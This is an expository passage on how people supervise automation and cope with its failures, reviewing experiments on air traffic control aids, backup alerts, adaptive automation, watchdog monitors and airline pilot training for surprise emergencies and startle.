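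Other tests of transparency have been less encouraging. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* compared a display that stated the variables behind the automation's advice with one that let people infer them. It found no significant difference in workload or in how often people accepted the advice. The study had only 16 participants and no group with an opaque system, so it provides little evidence on whether transparency helps. Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli varied transparency and personalisation in an experiment with 34 controllers and an AI aid, and report main effects of personalisation on how controllers performed and responded to the advice. Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of success, because a good display should lead people to reject bad advice.

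Manzey's experiment is a more serious objection to the free-lunch claim. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. The researchers called this "looking-but-not-seeing", and a better display may not prevent it. A display also has to receive correct data, which the speed displays on flight 447 did not.

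The vertical display if anything slightly improved routine work, which gives some support to the claim that transparency need not harm it. There is not yet proof that transparency removes the harm caused by automation failures. Wickens acknowledged that the full experiment, which would include failures at a lower degree of automation, had not yet been done.

### A simpler aid as a backup

A designer can also keep a highly automated system and add a simpler one that helps people check it. Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested this with 192 participants in a simulated air traffic control task. The simpler aid highlighted aircraft in conflict or close to it, and the more automated one resolved conflicts by itself. Each participant experienced one failure.

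| Aids in use | What failed | Missed failures, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | |
| Both | Resolving | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points more |

When only the resolving aid failed, people who also had highlighting noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people without it, which is a long time when two aircraft are converging. But highlighting helped only while it was reliable. People apparently used it to decide where to look, so they overlooked conflicts it did not mark, much as FirstEnergy's operators overlooked tripped lines after their alarms stopped working.

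Miss rates were highest when people used only the less automated of the two aids. This fits poorly with a simple version of the lumberjack effect, which would predict the most trouble with the aid that resolves conflicts itself. The kind of work automation does can evidently matter more than the degree of automation, and automation that directs people's attention is especially risky if it fails silently.

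Bowden's figures also give a rough idea of how independent a backup has to be. Adding highlighting reduced misses by 8 points when only the resolving aid failed and raised them by 15 when both failed. Highlighting would therefore reduce misses overall only if it failed in fewer than about 35 percent of the cases in which the resolving aid failed. Two aids that use the same sensors may well fail together more often than that, so a backup should have its own data where possible.

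### Handing work back to the operator

Adaptive automation changes how much it does while it is running. It may return a task to the operator at set times, after a particular event, or when measurements suggest that the operator is overloaded or inattentive. With adaptable automation, the operator decides when to change. Both are meant to keep people involved while still using automation the rest of the time.

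Set times for automation do not seem to achieve much. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, thirty people ran a simulated control task while watching a gauge, with automation allotted anywhere from none to all of the time. This share affected their workload and how well they watched the gauge, but it had little effect on their situation awareness or main-task performance compared with the level of automation.

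*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies, reports better results for adaptive automation in general. Adaptive automation improved measures of safety and failure handling by about 0.30 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55), so the average person using it would do better than about 62 percent of people without it. Workload improved by about 0.50 standard deviations.

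The comparison groups included people working entirely by hand as well as people with fixed automation, so some of the gain may come from having automation at all. The safety measures included awareness scores, which do not measure how well people cope with a failure.

Johnson found the largest benefits when the operator's state triggered the change, and the smallest and least consistent when a drop in performance triggered it. People may dislike a system that takes over whenever they make a mistake. In some of the studies, such systems increased operators' anxiety and fatigue.

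Adaptive automation also makes it harder to know whether the operator or the system is doing a task. An operator who expects the system to step in may fail to act when it does not, which is a new way of being out of the loop. Regular manual work should preserve skill, but only two of the 35 studies tested people's manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

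### Alarms that report their own failure

The grid operators whose alarms went silent in 2003 needed a simpler remedy, called a watchdog. This is a separate monitor that checks for a regular signal from the alarm system and alerts the operators if the signal stops.

The signal has to show that alarms are reaching the operators. FirstEnergy's computer staff checked only that the alarm program was running. A good monitor would send a harmless test alarm through the whole system every minute and confirm that it reached the operators' screens. The monitor should also run on separate equipment, because a fault in shared equipment could stop both it and the alarms.

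Such a monitor needs maintenance and will sometimes raise false alarms. Its main limitation is that it only detects when automation has stopped, so it misses automation that is still running but wrong. Uber's software in Tempe would have passed this kind of check until impact.

### Earlier and graded warnings

Automation that is still working can warn people that it is approaching its limits, instead of handing over control suddenly. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* describes a concept for doing this in air traffic management. The system would adapt the timing of its warnings to the situation but always give the same amount of information, so that people would know what to expect. The aim is to prevent stressful handovers without requiring people to monitor the automation constantly.

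Warning people earlier produces more false alarms, because predictions are less certain the further ahead they are made. For example, if one situation in 1,000 needs a person, and the system detects all of these but also warns wrongly in 1 percent of the others, it will give about ten false warnings for each true one. If warning earlier raises the false-alarm rate to 3 percent, there will be about thirty. Trapsilawati and colleagues cite research suggesting that an aid stops being useful once it is wrong more than about a quarter of the time, although people have tolerated frequent false alarms in some systems.

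Graded warnings might reduce this problem by distinguishing a possible danger from a probable one. The operator could glance at a mild caution but stop other tasks for an urgent alarm. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an unreliable alert helped them watch for nearby aircraft. An alert with three levels was no better than one with two. The researchers called for more research on alerts that express how likely a danger is, so the idea remains open.

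### Systems that make themselves safe

When a person has no time to take over, the system has to prevent the accident itself. Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with software that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot does not react, the software rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out during a training flight over Arizona. The software waits until almost the last moment, so it seldom interferes with pilots who are flying low on purpose.

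This approach needs a safe state that the system can reach. A car can usually stop, but an airliner has to keep flying, and the reactor at Three Mile Island still needed cooling after it shut itself down. A state that is safe for one machine may also cause trouble elsewhere, as happened when the robotaxis stood still during the San Francisco power cut.

The system must also detect when it is in danger and act despite the risk of a false alarm. Uber's engineers were unwilling to accept that risk, so their test car had no safe response when it needed one.

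### Which designs faced a true first failure

Researchers have tested three of these responses on people whose automation had never failed before: automating less, showing more of the data, and adding a simpler aid. Bowden's experiment is the largest. Trapsilawati's used professionals, but only about ten in each group. Endsley and Kiris used a breakdown that was obvious to everyone, so their experiment shows how people resume work, not whether they notice a hidden error.

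Manzey's test did involve a hidden error. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair, but more than 40 percent of those with an aid still followed the wrong diagnosis. An operator who has heard only that a system is extremely reliable might do worse.

The evidence on adaptive automation does not separate first failures from later ones. In the graded-alert experiment, the pilots used an imperfect alert throughout, so its mistakes could not have surprised them for long.

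Watchdogs and automatic safe states are much easier to test than a human supervisor's response, because the test doesn't depend on surprise. Engineers can stop an alarm program a hundred times and check whether the monitor reports it each time.

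## Training people for failures they have not seen

The remaining option on Sebok and Wickens's list is to train operators on failures. The main difficulty is that after one session the crew knows what to look for, so later sessions on the same failure test whether they can carry out the response, not whether they would recognise the need for it. A good simulator score may therefore be a poor guide to how someone will handle a new emergency. All three pilots of flight 447 had practised flying with unreliable speed readings, yet the crew did not use the procedure.

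### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In 2013 Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all 18 responded correctly when emergencies came in the form they had practised, but that the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form. Geven explained that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, which standard drills don't teach.

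The unfamiliar versions were both unexpected and different from the drill, so either difference could have caused the trouble. Annemarie Landman, a Dutch researcher, and her colleagues changed less between their two tests. Twenty airline pilots each recovered from two simulated stalls. One happened as the instructions had led them to expect. The other came about five seconds before the aircraft reached a landmark, after the researchers had distracted the pilot by asking for a rating of motion sickness. According to PsyPost (2018), pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them. Landman's explanation is that a surprised person first has to make sense of what is happening, and scripted training gives no practice in that.

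*Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* reports a similar result from a Boeing 737 simulator. In a surprise stall, fewer than a quarter of the airline pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure from their briefing. The rest would not necessarily have crashed, since a pilot can leave out a step and still recover.

### Hand control and the thinking behind it

Pilots may also have lost skills they once had. To find out which, Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 Boeing 747 pilots fly with and without various parts of the automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

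The pilots mostly controlled the airplane well by hand. On the arrival, flying without the autopilot or flight director, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities and strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude five times. They did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the airport without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. They could still operate the old radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next.

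Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally announce them.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator is wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All speed readings are wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

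Almost everyone noticed the faults, but many did not then check the other instruments. When the speed readings were false, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 of them correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

The researchers tested each pilot only once and had no record of how well the same pilots had flown years earlier, so the experiment shows where they were weak but not how much they had declined. An experiment from 1971 provides some evidence of decline. The pilots trained to proficiency and then did not fly for four months. They kept most of their hand control but lost much of their memory for procedures. In pilots who once learned it well, physical skill seems to last better than the thinking that goes with it, although Bainbridge had worried about physical skill in particular.

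This complicates the usual remedy of having pilots fly by hand more often. Steering by hand while following the flight director mainly exercises the skill that fades least. Also switching off the flight director may help more, partly because it keeps the pilot's mind on the flight. When asked at intervals, pilots said they were thinking about something unrelated 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, 12 percent when steering by hand with the flight director, and 7 percent when steering by hand without it.

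Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56) and set off more stall warnings (.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills by closely following what the automation is doing. But weaker pilots may also find the flight harder to follow, which lets their minds wander. More worryingly, pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in refresher training handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults.

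### Varied and unpredictable practice

In 2018 Landman's group tested whether less predictable training would help. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type unfamiliar to most of them. They all practised the same kinds of failure in 14 short runs over about half an hour. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and repeated each failure several times before moving on. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the order of the failures, varied their timing and the wind, and revealed what had failed only after the pilot had tried to deal with it once.

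The test was a new problem based on the same principle. During take-off one engine gradually lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. When one engine pulls harder than the other, the aircraft turns and rolls towards the weaker side. The pilot can correct this with the control surfaces, but they work less well as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots they cannot counter a strong pull from the good engine, so adding power makes the roll worse. The pilots had to land unusually fast, or come down steeply with little power, and none of them had practised such a landing.

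Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four in the predictable group lost control in the air. But during practice, the varied group had taken longer to identify some of the failures, so an instructor who judged the training by performance in those sessions might have preferred the predictable version.

The difference is large even for such a small sample, but the benefit may be narrow. All the pilots also faced an unrelated surprise, a speed display that gradually began to read too low, and varied practice made no significant difference to how they handled it. The practice helped pilots apply a principle they had practised to a new case, but there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. The test also came soon after the practice, so it cannot show whether the benefit would last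 until a pilot's next simulator session.

A later experiment gives a reason not to add as much variety as possible. In *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability* (Landman, Pennings and colleagues, 2022), 76 volunteers played a computer game at home, steering a spacecraft and disarming three kinds of mine, each with its own key sequence. One group practised a single sequence per session, another mixed the sequences from the start, and a third began with single sequences and mixed them later.

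People who had practised one sequence at a time were slowest on a test with mixed mines. People who had practised the sequences mixed together from the start made the most errors on a new kind of mine, whose sequence combined parts of two they knew. Perhaps they had never learned any sequence well enough to build on it. A week later, the differences between the groups had disappeared. The participants were gamers at home, not airline pilots, but this is one of the few experiments in this area to test people again after the day of training.

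### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Training can also aim to reduce complacency. Telling people that an automated aid may fail does little if they never see it fail. In 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the effect of letting people see such failures in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They trained 24 engineering students on a version of the simulated life-support system that Manzey later used to compare decision aids. All the students were told that the aid could fail, and for half of them it also failed to report two of the ten faults during practice.

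In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly but did not signal the tenth. Eight of the ten students who had only heard about failures (80 percent) missed this fault, compared with two of the eleven who had experienced one (18 percent). When the aid missed another fault later, the groups did about equally well, presumably because the students who had only heard about failures had learned from the first real one.

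At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students followed it, with almost no difference between groups. Seeing the aid miss faults had taught students not to rely on it to report every fault, but had not taught them to doubt its diagnoses. In a related experiment, the Berlin group showed trainees wrong diagnoses instead. These trainees then checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look for faults more when the aid reported none.

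An instructor therefore has to demonstrate the failure of each important function separately. A FirstEnergy operator who had practised with a wrong state estimate might still have trusted a silent alarm screen. The method is also limited to failures that somebody has thought of. The students practised and took the test in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show how long their caution would last, and months of flawless operation might well reduce it.

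In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Manzey and Raja Parasuraman concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's alarms and advice without enough checking. They are right that neither can eliminate it, but a drop in missed faults from 80 to 18 percent is worth having, even from a small experiment.

### Managing startle

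Some airlines also teach pilots to manage their shock. EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* describes research the agency funded on this, and one large European airline introduced a version of the resulting method in 2017. Once the aircraft is under control, the pilot announces a "reset", sits back, breathes slowly, relaxes the shoulders and arms, and checks on the other pilot. The crew then call out what they observe before deciding what it means.

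Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed 239 of the airline's roughly 3,500 pilots. Of the 217 who had been startled or surprised in service, 39 percent had used the method. Most users rated it moderately or very useful. Some pilots who had not used it said they had felt an urge to act quickly. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the "startle paradox", because the method is hardest to use when it would help most. Unlike the simulator experiments, the survey covers real flights over several years. However, it records only opinions, and pilots who liked the method may have been more likely to answer.

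Startle and surprise may also need different training. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots respond to spoken numbers while flying eight simulated scenarios, some with events such as a lightning strike or a blank display. Pilots who reported being more startled responded more slowly, but surprise was not significantly linked to response speed. Breathing exercises might help with startle, but pilots will not learn from them what a strange reading means.

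Louella Bagley and colleagues at Griffith University interviewed 18 pilots who had coped with real emergencies (General Aviation News, 2025). The pilots relied heavily on training and standard procedures, but also credited emotional stability, improvisation and knowledge of the aircraft's systems. Without interviews with pilots who coped badly, we can't tell whether these qualities explain why the 18 coped.

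### What regulators require and advise

An upset is an unexpected aircraft attitude that threatens loss of control. European and US regulators now require airlines to train pilots to prevent upsets and recover from them, and their guidance covers startle and surprise. The US rule also requires pilots to practise slow flight, flying by hand without reliable speed readings and, since 2019, full stalls. Since December 2019, trainee airline pilots in Europe have also had to do at least three hours of upset training in a real aeroplane, where they can experience forces and fear that a simulator cannot reproduce.

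These rules fill several of the gaps that flight 447 exposed, but they do not ensure that training is unpredictable. Licence checks use standard scenarios, which is fair to candidates but lets them know roughly what to expect. An airline can also meet a requirement to practise stalls by giving pilots a stall they expect.

Regulators mostly give advice on routine manual flying. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, and EASA issued similar advice that year. The FAA's broader 2022 guidance on managing the flight path recommends that airlines have a policy on manual flying. Airlines had often had policies that favoured automation. Kathy Abbott, an FAA human-factors specialist, said in remarks reported by the Flight Safety Foundation that these could suggest to pilots that their employers did not trust them to fly. *Flight rules for clinical AI* cites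 one senior pilot's term, "children of the magenta line", for younger colleagues who had come to depend on the computer-drawn route.

Practising hand flying on passenger flights adds work and some risk. Simulators avoid the risk, and Casner and colleagues think cheaper computer-based ones might be enough for practising navigation and diagnosis.

No published study appears to show that these rules have reduced accidents. Such an effect would be difficult to show because airliners so rarely crash after a loss of control. If, for example, there were two such crashes a year worldwide and training halved that number, there would be five in five years instead of ten. But even if training had no effect, five or fewer would occur by chance in about 7 percent of five-year periods. Airlines also replaced probes, changed stall procedures and bought newer aircraft over the same years, so a real fall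 in crashes would not show which change had caused it.

### Training as a substitute for a better design

Critics object that training shifts responsibility for a design fault onto the operator. A manufacturer can correct a misleading display once, whereas an airline has to train every pilot, repeatedly, to work around it. If a pilot then fails, investigators can conclude that the pilot did not follow the training. Official reports attributed the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 in New York, which also followed a stall, to the crew's actions. *A sociotechnical systems analysis of aircraft aerodynamic stall events* instead traces the events beyond the crew to regulators and government agencies.

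The usual reply is that no design anticipates every situation. In a 2022 review for the FAA, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues argue that advanced aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to write a procedure for each. They expect unexpected events to become rarer and more unusual as automation improves, so crews will need to solve problems flexibly. The pilots of Qantas flight 72 did this in 2008, and so did the AWS engineers in 2025, who had no procedure for restoring their server leases.

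The reply is right about failures nobody has foreseen, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place. The experiments also suggest that training is weakest for unforeseen failures, where the argument most depends on it, because varied practice and exposure to failures have helped mainly with problems related to the ones people practised. A manufacturer that wants to rely on training for a known fault should first have to give ordinary crews the kind of surprise test Wickens proposed in 1995 and count how many cope.
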